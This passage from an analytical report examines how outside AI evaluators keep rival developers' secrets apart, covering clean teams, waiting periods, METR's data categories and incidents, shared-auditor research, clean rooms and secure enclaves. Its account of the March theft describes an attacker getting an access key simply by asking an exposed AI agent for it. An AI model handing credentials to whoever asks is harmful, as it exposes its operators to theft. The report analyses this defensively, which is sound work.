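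The simplest solution is to let only A's models read A's material, but the evaluator would then depend on one of those models to describe how A's models behave, and it might be the one under investigation. An open-weight model on the evaluator's own computers would avoid both problems, if it were good enough for the job.

### What the team may pass on

Executives who read a merger team's report are deciding whether to buy the company and at what price, and combined figures are often enough for that. An evaluator writes for the public, who have to trust the team's judgement when they cannot see the evidence. In a merger, the buyer's lawyers review the report and mainly worry that letting too much information through will attract an FTC case. A developer's reviewers care how the findings make their company look, which helps explain the fights over publication in the autumn of 2026.

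FTC staff suggest that merging companies could have an independent agent collect and combine sensitive data. An evaluator and a developer could similarly appoint someone to check a draft only for secrets. That person would need to understand the material well enough to recognise a secret, and would then have to join the clean team.

Combining figures also hides less when there are few companies. If an evaluator published the average of two developers' results, each could subtract its own and calculate the other's exactly. With four developers, each could still work out the total for the other three. FTC staff similarly warn that redacting documents for a company's bidders takes more care in a market with only a few well-known players, and that bidders may be able to piece documents together.

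The rules for handling files need less adaptation. FTC staff tell companies to check that clean team members don't save confidential files on shared drives that their colleagues can open. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a secret copy of its code for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can access.

### Recusal and financial interests

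Recusal means stepping aside from a particular job because of a conflict of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organisation to recusing anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. The rule is mainly meant to prevent bias. As worded, it would let a researcher who owned shares in developer B help evaluate developer A, although she would have a reason to pass on A's secrets. A rule designed to protect secrets would also cover shares in A's rivals.

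Brundage and colleagues would exclude fewer people, because many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the leading companies and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. They recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company under audit, and that everyone else involved disclose any shares they own. Telling people to sell their shares may not work, because former employees of a private company may be unable to do so at short notice. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses free computing credits from the companies.

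Individual recusal does not help when the whole organisation has a conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Faculty would struggle to meet that standard at Anthropic, given Accenture's existing business there.

A developer might also buy its evaluator. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A developer that bought an evaluator would get its staff, along with whatever they remembered about other developers. Promises by individual researchers not to change jobs would not prevent this. Commercial contracts often let one side end the agreement if the other changes ownership, and developers could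 ask evaluators for a similar clause that also required them to return or destroy files.

### Waiting periods in both directions

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. They are concerned about independence, because auditors may go easy on former colleagues or on a company they hope to join. Waiting periods can also protect secrets, but for that purpose they apply to different moves.

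| Career move | Danger to secrets | Danger to independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From developer A to an evaluator testing A | Low, because she already knew A's secrets | High, because she may have friends or shares there |
| From developer A to an evaluator testing B | She may reveal A's methods to the evaluator or to B | She may favour A |
| From an evaluator to developer A, after testing A | Low for A, but high for B if she tested B too | High, because she may have wanted the job while testing |
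| From an evaluator to developer B, after testing A | High for A | Lower, unless she was harsh on A to please B |

A rule that covers only staff moves between an evaluator and the company it audited would miss the move that company has most reason to fear, which is the evaluator's staff joining a competitor.

OpenAI's November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes "cool off periods" among its protocols. People move between AI developers and evaluators. Two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October had earlier worked for evaluators, Mikita Balesni at Apollo and Tomek Korbak at Britain's AI Security Institute. Evaluators also recruit from one another. METR's staff list includes Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation as a researcher at Redwood.

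Long waiting periods can exclude the people who best understand how a developer trains its models, because they are often those who did it recently. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. The lead auditor might then lead in name only, with the subcontractor doing all the real work. Brundage and colleagues think this could happen under any conflict rule, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

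Secrecy is harder to protect when a researcher leaves the evaluator. A waiting period after a failed merger is easy to enforce because the clean team member normally still works for the buyer, which can keep her out of sales jobs. An evaluator can likewise keep a researcher who has studied A's training methods off assignments involving B for a year, but it cannot easily stop her from resigning and going to work for B.

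In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR all have their headquarters, a contract usually cannot stop her either. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain people from practising a lawful profession or trade, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. The leading case is *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm, had agreed that for 18 months after leaving he would not do similar work for clients he had recently served. The state's Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement and rejected the argument that narrow restrictions should survive. Since 2024, state law has also treated such agreements as unenforceable wherever people signed them.

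English courts, by contrast, can enforce a non-compete clause that goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Apollo, based in London, could therefore hold its staff to a short waiting period more easily than METR could, at least while they stayed in England. If an Apollo researcher moved to San Francisco to join a developer, the Californian rule might protect her.

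A California evaluator can still require secrecy after a researcher leaves, and the developer can sue if she uses or reveals its trade secrets. But the developer has to show more than a risk that she might do so. Courts in some other states have barred people from taking jobs in which they would "inevitably" use a former employer's secrets, but a California appeals court rejected that approach in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). An evaluator can also pay a departing researcher to stay on for a few months in unrelated work, although she remains free to resign.

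US accounting rules avoid the problem by restricting the firm. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company if one of the company's top executives, such as the finance chief, worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. The executive can take the job, but the company has to find another auditor. A similar rule for AI evaluators would discourage their staff from softening findings in the hope of being hired. With so few evaluators, it would also let developers remove one they disliked by hiring a member of its staff. It would not keep A's secrets from B, because it would restrict only evaluations of B, the company that hired her.

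### Observers

In October 2026, Reuters reported, citing a single unnamed source, that two further measures were under discussion. Developers' employees would observe embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one developer would not be allowed to work at another at the same time.

An observer can notice someone photographing a screen and can answer technical questions on the spot, but computer logs detect most kinds of copying more cheaply. OpenAI is already supplying Transluce's team with devices for use on its premises, and a company that supplies the devices can usually control what leaves them. Neither logs nor an observer can stop a researcher from remembering a training method.

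Observers would also see which tests the evaluator ran and which documents it asked for. The company could use that knowledge to prepare for the next visit. Brundage and colleagues argue that secure testing environments should prevent the audited company from observing or influencing the tests, partly so that it can't teach its models to pass them.

The effect on interviews would probably be worse. In an NPR story that Boise State Public Radio republished, Sydney Von Arx said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She values those conversations because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI dismissed three people in October over their handling of sensitive information, and an engineer who knows this is unlikely to volunteer much in front of a colleague from the security team.

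In US patent litigation, court orders that let one side's experts inspect the other's source code often allow the owner to watch them, but only to make sure they don't copy or record it without permission. An AI developer could accept a similar compromise, choosing observers from outside the team under review and keeping them out of interviews. It would then miss most of what observers could otherwise learn about the evaluation, and might decide that logs were enough.

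### One developer at a time

The ban on working at two developers at once could apply to individual researchers or to whole organisations, and the burden it imposes depends heavily on which.

A rule that applies to individuals rather than the whole organisation closely resembles an ordinary clean team. The six METR employees inside Anthropic would not work inside OpenAI during the same months, though their colleagues could. Even this rule would strain a small organisation. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If all five wanted an embedded team of six at once, METR would need 30 people, and its website lists 27 technical staff. A waiting period between placements would reduce the number available further.

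If the rule applied to organisations, METR could not have tested the internal models of four rival developers for its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR made an agreement with OpenAI in November, a month after its staff gained employee-like access to Anthropic, which suggests that neither developer insisted on such a restriction. Californian law would probably treat it more leniently than a clause restricting employees, because the state's Supreme Court decided in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that courts should judge restraints in contracts between businesses by whether they are reasonable.

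Exclusivity can also make evaluators less independent. If they must wait months before moving to another developer, it is easiest to leave them at the same company, where they make friends and get used to its way of doing things. US accounting rules try to prevent this by making the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years. A developer worried about secrets would prefer to keep the same few outsiders for as long as possible, which should worry a sceptical member of the public.

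Experience with several developers also makes evaluators better at their work. A researcher who has seen how developer B monitors its AI agents knows which gaps to look for at developer A. She can ask A whether it checks for a particular kind of failure without explaining why she thought of it. But if the question is specific enough, A may infer B's methods from it.

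## Barriers inside an evaluator that works for rival developers

If an evaluator cannot stop a researcher from leaving for a rival, it can still limit how much she knows when she leaves. Apollo Research's published principle is to share confidential information with as few people as practical. METR, which has worked with five competing developers, has published far more detail.

### How METR separates its projects

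METR described its confidentiality policy in February 2026. It wrote the rules mainly to prevent leaks through conversation and its computer systems. They also reduce what a dishonest employee could take, because each person knows less.

Suppose developer A offers METR a model three months before its planned release. METR gives the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the company "playful-panda lab". This way, nobody has to check who is within earshot before speaking.

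METR's six confidentiality levels cover its funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as unreleased models. Slack channels and documents have a prefix showing their level, so staff don't have to remember what is secret. The model playful-panda is at the restricted end, so its capabilities and evaluation date are secret even within METR. Nobody can share a document outside METR without explicitly marking it for sharing.

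The team then makes a private copy of METR's code. The software that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer is public, and METR's core team can read the code that analyses the results. Colleagues could therefore learn about playful-panda from edits to the shared version, for instance that the model accepts much longer inputs than its predecessor. Only the people on the evaluation can send the model prompts or read its answers, and METR's evaluation platform enforces this by checking which models each researcher may see.

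The barrier covers what a team learns about a particular model. METR shares its general methods, test tasks and infrastructure more widely inside the organisation, and eventually publishes much of this work.

New staff undergo background and reference checks, then one-to-one training in which a trainer asks them sensitive questions in realistic settings. For example, someone at a conference might ask whether METR has tried A's next model. The policy includes standard replies, which protect the secret only if staff also use them when METR has not tried the model.

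Staff may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at certain tasks. Except in official communications, METR asks them to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no developer has a model close to being able to do a task. Such a remark from someone who has tested unreleased models would reveal information about all of those models.

The policy also lists mistakes that are easy to make. The title of a calendar event can appear on the display outside a meeting room, and people outside may overhear a conversation through thin walls. A researcher who bets on a public prediction market about a subject she knows from work may move the price. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses, though it can only include those that somebody noticed and reported. METR reviews them afterwards and praises people who handle secrets carefully.

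### Four categories of data

In August, METR (2026) published a simpler scheme that sorts its data and access keys by sensitivity. An access key is a string of characters that lets a program use a developer's models.

| Category | Data | Access keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Published | Transcripts and results that METR has released | None |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts that involve only public models | Keys to public models |
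| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or outputs that include a model's hidden reasoning | Keys to hidden reasoning, unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive information | Model architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

METR keeps the third and fourth categories behind information barriers and tries to make the first two easy for researchers to use. It calls the scheme simplified because some models fall between categories. For example, a public model that the government restricts goes in the third category.

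These categories rank data by how much harm a leak could do, regardless of who owns it. Unreleased models from A and B both belong in the third category, so a researcher with a general permission to read that category could read both. The project-by-project permissions keep A's transcripts from B's team.

### The theft in March

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server through a web application written largely by AI. The researcher had deliberately put the application on the public internet behind a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled the login and left the server open for several days.

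METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for words associated with AI agents. The attacker asked one of the agents for its access key and got it, then added their own login so they could return. Over three weeks, they used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits on running public models. METR lost no money because the developer had given it the credits for free.

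The theft went unnoticed partly because METR's real evaluations also use enormous amounts of computing and produce strange error messages. Not every user of METR's usage dashboard could see the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding its limits. Because the credits were free, there was no bill to attract attention. METR also could not set a spending limit on the key.

Once METR traced the usage to the server, it revoked the researcher's access, replaced the exposed keys, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. Its security consultant, Calif, found no sign that the attacker had obtained anything beyond the one key. METR then tightened its rules on putting its keys or data on outside machines, required a security review before researchers put applications online, and added spending alerts where it could.

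The separation worked here because the researcher had no access to either sensitive category, so the attacker could take nothing from them. This protection did not depend on the researcher being careful, which is the best argument for giving people only the access they need. But it did not help anyone detect the theft. If the researcher had been assigned to an unreleased model and had put that key on the same server, the attacker could have used it for three weeks.

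### The exposed database in May

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to the most advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords, scanned newly launched services and sent staff deceptive messages. METR has not linked the hackers to the March thief.

Around the same time, METR accidentally made one of its databases queryable through its public transcript website. The queries returned only public data by default, but someone could have exploited a bug to read unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold only second-category data, from models that were already public, but METR had included some third-category transcripts by mistake.

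An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR took the service offline and paid the researcher a reward. The hackers had probed the service in passing, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to exploit the bug, work out which transcripts mattered and download them without triggering an error message, which METR considers highly unlikely. METR had taken the service down for other reasons in the first days of the attack, then restored it without noticing the bug. The hackers did not try the service again.

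METR's access controls relied on someone having put each transcript in the right place. Codenames and private copies of code don't protect a transcript stored in the wrong database, and any colleague with permission to search that database might have been able to read it. Such a mistake could breach the barrier between A's team and B's even if nobody hacked the system.

METR now runs its public applications on systems separate from its internal ones, so that a fault in a public service cannot expose internal data. It also records more database queries and has hired a security lead. Its listed fixes do not include a search for misfiled transcripts, which would catch the original error with little effort, though METR also mentioned various improvements without describing them.

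Both incidents involved outsiders, so they provide little evidence about whether METR's teams keep secrets from one another. METR's disclosure was voluntary. Several developers saw it before publication and asked for minor wording changes.

### Four developers and 24 researchers

Suppose an evaluator with 24 researchers is testing unreleased models for four rival developers, A, B, C and D, and assigns a separate team of six to each. If the teams keep to their own files, six people know each developer's secrets and nobody knows the secrets of more than one developer.

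Suppose, though, that only one of the 24 knows how to study a model's internals, and all four teams need her. She could then compare any two of the four developers, which makes six pairs of rivals. With five developers, there would be ten pairs.

Training a second specialist would help a lot. If each took two developers, information could pass through a specialist only between A and B or between C and D. The evaluator could choose the pairs so that the fiercest competitors never shared a specialist.

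Moving whole teams between developers is worse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) lists rotation between successive reviews as one way to stop evaluators from getting too friendly with a developer. In the example, if A's team moves to B, B's to C, C's to D and D's to A, all 24 researchers will know two developers' secrets after one move.

| Staffing | Researchers who know more than one developer's secrets | Pairs of rivals connected |
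| --- | --- | --- |
| Four separate teams of six | 0 | 0 |
| One specialist serves all four developers | 1 | 6 |
| Two specialists serve two developers each | 2 | 2 |
| Every team moves to another developer once | 24 | 4 |
| Every team moves twice | 24 | 6 |

The table makes rotation look somewhat worse than it is, because some secrets expire. A's release date is no use to B after the release, though a training method may still be valuable when the team arrives at B a year later.

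### Specialists and managers above the barrier

METR's practice of sharing its general methods partly solves the problem for specialists. A specialist can write one test and give it to all four teams, and each team can run it on its own model in its private copy of the code. She does not need to see any results while the test works, but if it fails on A's model, she may have to read A's transcripts to find out why.

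Managers are harder to keep behind a barrier because someone has to move staff between projects, check draft reports and notice when two teams judge the same behaviour differently. Charnock and colleagues recommend that staff who are not embedded at a developer periodically review the embedded team's findings, to protect the team's independence. If one senior person reviews all four teams' work, she connects the same six pairs as the specialist. The evaluator could give each developer a different reviewer, but it would then lose the one person who could spot inconsistencies between teams.

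Comparing developers raises the same problem. The four developers in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* all answered a detailed questionnaire, partly with non-public information. Unless a separate team handled each company's answers throughout, somebody at METR knew non-public facts about more than one of the rivals.

Embedded evaluators may also learn things that nobody meant to show them, because they can overhear conversations and employees may tell them more in person than they would in writing. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating them away from unrelated work. They also argue that, with strong enough restrictions, embedded evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than a developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. That comparison is fair for an evaluator who has worked at only one developer, but a specialist at a shared evaluator may know four companies'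 secrets at once, while an employee normally knows only their own company's current secrets.

### What happens when rivals share an auditor

No comparable research exists on AI evaluators, but accounting researchers have studied whether information spills over between companies that share an auditor. *Proprietary information spillovers and supplier choice* (Aobdia, 2015) found that rival companies were reluctant to hire the same audit firm because they feared such spillovers. Aobdia's dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors, and mergers between large audit firms to separate this fear from other reasons for choosing a firm. The reluctance was stronger in concentrated industries. Frontier AI is also concentrated, but its developers have few evaluators to choose from.

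Kang, Lennox and Pandey, in *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, found that rival companies avoided sharing an audit partner, the senior accountant in charge of an audit, when they thought a leak would be costly. The same worry did not stop them from using the same office. For companies that were not worried, sharing a partner could mean lower fees and fewer accounting errors. In the staffing example, developers might likewise accept a shared evaluator but object to a shared specialist, even though she might do better work for having seen all four.

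The companies may underestimate how much information spreads within an office. Tian, Yan and Zuo found that clients of the same local audit office learned about one another's inventions. The effect was much weaker among companies that shared only a national firm. The inventions were already public in patents, and the researchers think auditors helped clients recognise which patents were worth attention. They do not conclude that auditors leaked confidential technical information.

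An AI evaluator could do the same without revealing any documents. Hundreds of published papers propose ways to train models. A researcher who knows that the method in one of them worked for A might become more interested in that paper and mention it to B, without realising that she was drawing on a secret.

There is some evidence that sharing an auditor affects competitors. *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance* examined companies that switched to a competitor's former auditor. The switches were associated with better operating performance, and the companies paid significantly higher fees, apparently without getting a higher-quality auditor. This is consistent with companies paying for knowledge of a rival's operations, although no one observed that knowledge being passed on. Financial auditors see different things from AI evaluators, so the study is better evidence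 for the general worry about shared auditors than for the size of the risk in AI. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies that share auditors may have the same worry. They want a much larger pool of auditors, mainly for other reasons, and that would also give rivals more chance to choose separate ones.

### AI tools that belong to a rival

An evaluator that uses B's model to read A's transcripts sends those transcripts to B. Some developers offer zero data retention, a setting under which they promise not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Even if B kept that promise, its computers would still have to process the text, so METR would be trusting B with A's secrets, if only briefly. B could also see how many requests METR sent and when, and a sudden burst would suggest that METR had received something large to analyse. METR's February post gives no rule on which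 AI models may read which developer's transcripts, so A would be wise to ask for one in its contract.

An AI assistant can also weaken the barrier between teams. If one assistant could search all four teams' folders, anyone able to question it could get information from any of them. In March, the attacker got METR's key by asking an agent for it. An assistant is safer if it has only the permissions of the project it is working on and keeps no memory of other projects.

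METR limits the applications and browser extensions that can run on its computers, which makes it harder for a researcher to install an unapproved assistant. The researcher in March was using a personal server, where those limits did not apply.

Ordinary office software could also expose a developer's secrets to a rival. METR uses Google Workspace, and Google competes with the other developers METR has worked with. METR encrypts certain sensitive documents so that only authorised computers can decrypt them, which keeps Google from reading them. Nothing suggests that Google would read a customer's files to gain a competitive advantage, but encryption means that developer A doesn't have to trust Google not to.

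### When a rival buys into the evaluator

Barriers between teams matter less if one of the rivals gains influence over the whole organisation. The best recent example is Scale AI, which labels training data for developers rather than evaluating their models. Its customers included Google, OpenAI and Meta. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on advanced AI. Other Scale employees were expected to follow him.

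Customers had often given Scale proprietary data and prototype products. The Star's *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), a Reuters story, cited five people who said that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and plans to a rival. Google planned to leave, Microsoft was pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave. Verdict reported that Google accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025.

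OpenAI also stopped using Scale, but its departure is weaker evidence. Its spokesperson said it had begun winding down the work before the deal because it needed more specialised data. Days before that announcement, its finance chief had said it would keep working with Scale. None of these reports described Meta seeing a rival's data. Google was ready to abandon a large contract because Meta might see its data, which suggests that it would not have relied on barriers inside a company that Meta half owned. Even after a customer left, Scale's staff would still know what they had already learned from its work.

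An evaluator has come close to a similar deal. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer, while trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of that report, put the proposed price at more than four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation from February. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. If Goodfire had accepted, other developers would have faced the choice that Google faced with Scale.

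Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire's researchers are now studying signals from inside OpenAI's training runs. A stake that small probably gives Anthropic no influence over them. Apollo avoids the risk of investor influence by refusing investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. METR is a non-profit funded by donations, so a developer cannot buy shares in it but can still hire its staff.

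A developer that wants its contract to cover a sale of the evaluator has to define a sale carefully. Many commercial agreements count only the transfer of a majority stake as a change of control, which would exclude a purchase like Meta's of 49 per cent of Scale. A clause written for AI evaluators could instead apply when any competing developer acquires more than a few per cent of the evaluator or hires its chief executive.

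## Clean rooms and secure enclaves: testing without handing the material over

A clean team learns a developer's secrets and has to keep them confidential. A clean room lets the team read the secrets but is meant to stop anyone from taking copies away. In a secure enclave, a computer runs the test and the evaluator never reads the secrets.

### Inspection under supervision

In the simplest clean room, the evaluator reads files on a computer in the developer's office and leaves with approved notes. For less sensitive material, the evaluator can use a remote desktop, which shows the screen of a computer in the developer's data centre, so the files never reach the evaluator's laptop.

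Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out the controls a clean room needs. They wrote about internal auditors, who check a company's own practices and report to its board, but companies often bring in outside specialists for that work. Auditors who read policies and finance records would use the company's ordinary systems. Those who examine weights, dangerous-capability tests or evidence from security incidents would work in a clean room with no outside network access and no way to export data.

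| Control | What Gomez and colleagues propose | What can still get out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | A remote desktop on a separate network that connects only to approved models, with the clipboard, external drives and screen capture disabled | Anything a phone can photograph |
| Physical | For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, attendance at a secure room in the developer's headquarters | Anything a person can remember |
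| Monitoring | Logs of everything the evaluator does, except passwords | The evaluator's test questions, which the developer can read in the logs |
| Evidence | Records of who opened, changed or copied each file | Facts that never went into a file |

Another suggested safeguard is to limit how long access lasts and how many requests an evaluator can make. OpenAI did this in 2025 when it let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. A cap on requests makes it hard to collect enough text to train an imitation of the model, though it does little to protect a secret that appears in the first answer.

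These are proposals, and Gomez and colleagues do not describe a developer that uses all of them. They want auditors to offer only "limited assurance" when a company cannot give technical access even under these controls, and to explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

### A precedent from the copyright cases

The best-documented clean room at an AI developer comes from litigation, where the visitors were the developer's opponents and had a court's backing. Authors including Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay sued OpenAI in California for training its models on their books, and their experts needed to see the training data. According to Futurism, OpenAI had never let an outside party view that data before.

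Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a magistrate judge adopted a protocol the two sides had agreed on. The experts would work in a secure room in San Francisco, on a computer isolated from the internet and every other network. TechStory listed the rules for visitors, who had to sign non-disclosure agreements and leave phones, computers and cameras outside. They could take notes on a computer in the room but could not copy training data into them. At the end of each day, OpenAI's representatives would supervise the transfer of the notes to another device.

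A rule against copying data does not stop a visitor from describing it in writing. An expert who noticed that OpenAI had removed a certain kind of web page could have recorded that in a sentence.

The plaintiffs eventually wanted more access than the clean room allowed. OpenAI offered a compromise limited to 20,000 words from one dataset, and argued that handing over the whole dataset would put it on a less secure system. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce* (2025), the court ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset anyway. Because of the security concerns, it sealed details such as the dataset's size and told the parties to file a stronger security protocol. An evaluator that finds a clean room too restrictive has no judge to appeal to, unless its contract names someone to settle disputes.

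In a separate case in New York, OpenAI gave The New York Times and the Daily News two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on OpenAI's hardware, to search the training data for their articles. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024) reports that the publishers' lawyers and experts spent over 150 hours searching from 1 November. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased all the search data on one of the machines, in what the publishers' lawyers called an accident.

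OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folder structure. According to the lawyers' letter, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence*, the experts could no longer use the recovered data to determine where the publishers' articles had gone into OpenAI's models, so they had to start again. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, reported the loss of a week's worth of results. In July 2026, The New York Times asked the court, among other things, to make OpenAI pay for the time that lawyers and experts had spent reviewing material in what the parties call the "Sandbox" (*NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI*, 2026).

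The same accident could ruin an AI evaluation. In a clean room, the evaluator's notes, code and unfinished analysis sit on machines that the developer's engineers maintain, and the ban on exports prevents the evaluator from keeping a backup elsewhere. A contract could require a daily encrypted backup on a drive that stays in the building, and notice before anyone resets a machine. Losing a week of work would be serious for an assessor such as Transluce, which has six weeks at OpenAI.

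### Sending questions instead of people

An evaluator can also send in a program to run on the data instead of getting direct access. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with EleutherAI, a research group that hosted a private set of training data for the trial. The evaluator first received mock data with the same layout as the real data but invented contents. It wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it. EleutherAI read the code, ran it on the real data, inspected the results and released a summary.

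The search looked for three harmless or common microbes as stand-ins for dangerous ones. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* reports that it flagged about 60 of more than 200,000 documents. It found 79 per cent of the documents about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* but only 57 per cent of those about influenza, and only about a fifth of the documents it flagged for influenza were relevant. An evaluator who could read the documents would quickly have seen why and improved the search. OpenMined could not read them, so it had to rely on EleutherAI to look.

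The method has two other weaknesses. EleutherAI saw the evaluator's code, and the evaluator had to trust that EleutherAI had run it on the promised data. OpenMined acknowledged the need for stronger assurance on the second point.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the general problem precisely. P_M is the developer's private information, and R_E is the information the evaluator needs from the developer. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. P_E is the evaluator's private information, and R_M is the information the developer needs from the evaluator. If those overlap as well, the problem is mutual. For example, the evaluator needs to run the weights, which the developer wants to hide. The developer wants to see that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, but watching would expose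 the evaluator's secret test questions.

Evaluators have reasons to hide their questions from developers. A developer that logs the questions may train on them, even by accident, and the model's next score will then partly reflect memorization. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. In an ordinary test, the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers and relies on the developer's promise not to keep them.

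A developer that can watch an evaluation may be able to improve it. Anthropic said in 2023 that it could have helped an evaluator now called METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of that help by telling evaluators more about the model. They also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and reports to each side only what it needs, though developers may not want to give up that much control. A secure enclave is an attempt to use hardware as the intermediary.

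### How an enclave runs a test

Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions and developer A has an unreleased model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that would go roughly as follows.

1. The two sides agree on a program that puts the questions to the model and sends the answers to the evaluator. If they need to, they swap a fake model and fake questions so that each can write its part without the other's secrets. Each side reads and approves the code.
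2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud company and starts it. The side that rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software, from the operating system up to the test program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The processor signs the hashes with a private key that it derives from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. The signed statement is the attestation.
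4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hashes against those of the software it approved. It also sends the machine a random number and looks for that number in the reply, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
5. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave has just created. Each side uses it to set up an encrypted channel and sends in its material. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the cloud company's staff see only scrambled data.
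6. The program runs and releases the agreed output. The machine then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The attestation proves which software is running, but that software may still be unsafe. If remote login was left on by mistake in the approved system, an administrator could log in and change the program after the check. Someone therefore has to read all the source code, and the evaluator needs to know that this code produced the hash it received. The best way to show this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file, and so an identical hash.

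The lowest layer, the firmware inside the chip, is closed, so users have to trust Intel or AMD. The cloud company alone should not be able to read the data, but it could if it colluded with the chip manufacturer. For most evaluations, assuming that the two won't collude is much more comfortable than trusting the developer's server logs.

The procedure gets harder when the program for running a model contains inventions that the developer would not show an evaluator. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on such programs being built from thousands of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. These operations are public and cannot send anything over a network. The developer blacks out the sensitive passages, and a tool checks that those passages call only operations on an agreed list. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden code is not sending out the test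 questions. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

### The 2024 and 2026 trials

OpenMined first tried an enclave for AI evaluation in 2024, with Anthropic and what was then Britain's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the pilot used stand-ins for real secrets. The model was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset. The pilot ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

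Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to move the files, run the model and return the results. People spent the remaining time, nearly 27 minutes, agreeing on a five-row test, even though it involved no real secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the run took under two hours once the model and data were in place. Neither the 28 minutes nor the two-hour figure predicts how long a large model would take.

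Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the institute could see the model's structure but not its weights. Bucknall and colleagues criticised the exposure of the model's structure and noted that the trial covered only benchmarking, in which the evaluator asks a fixed set of questions and scores the answers.

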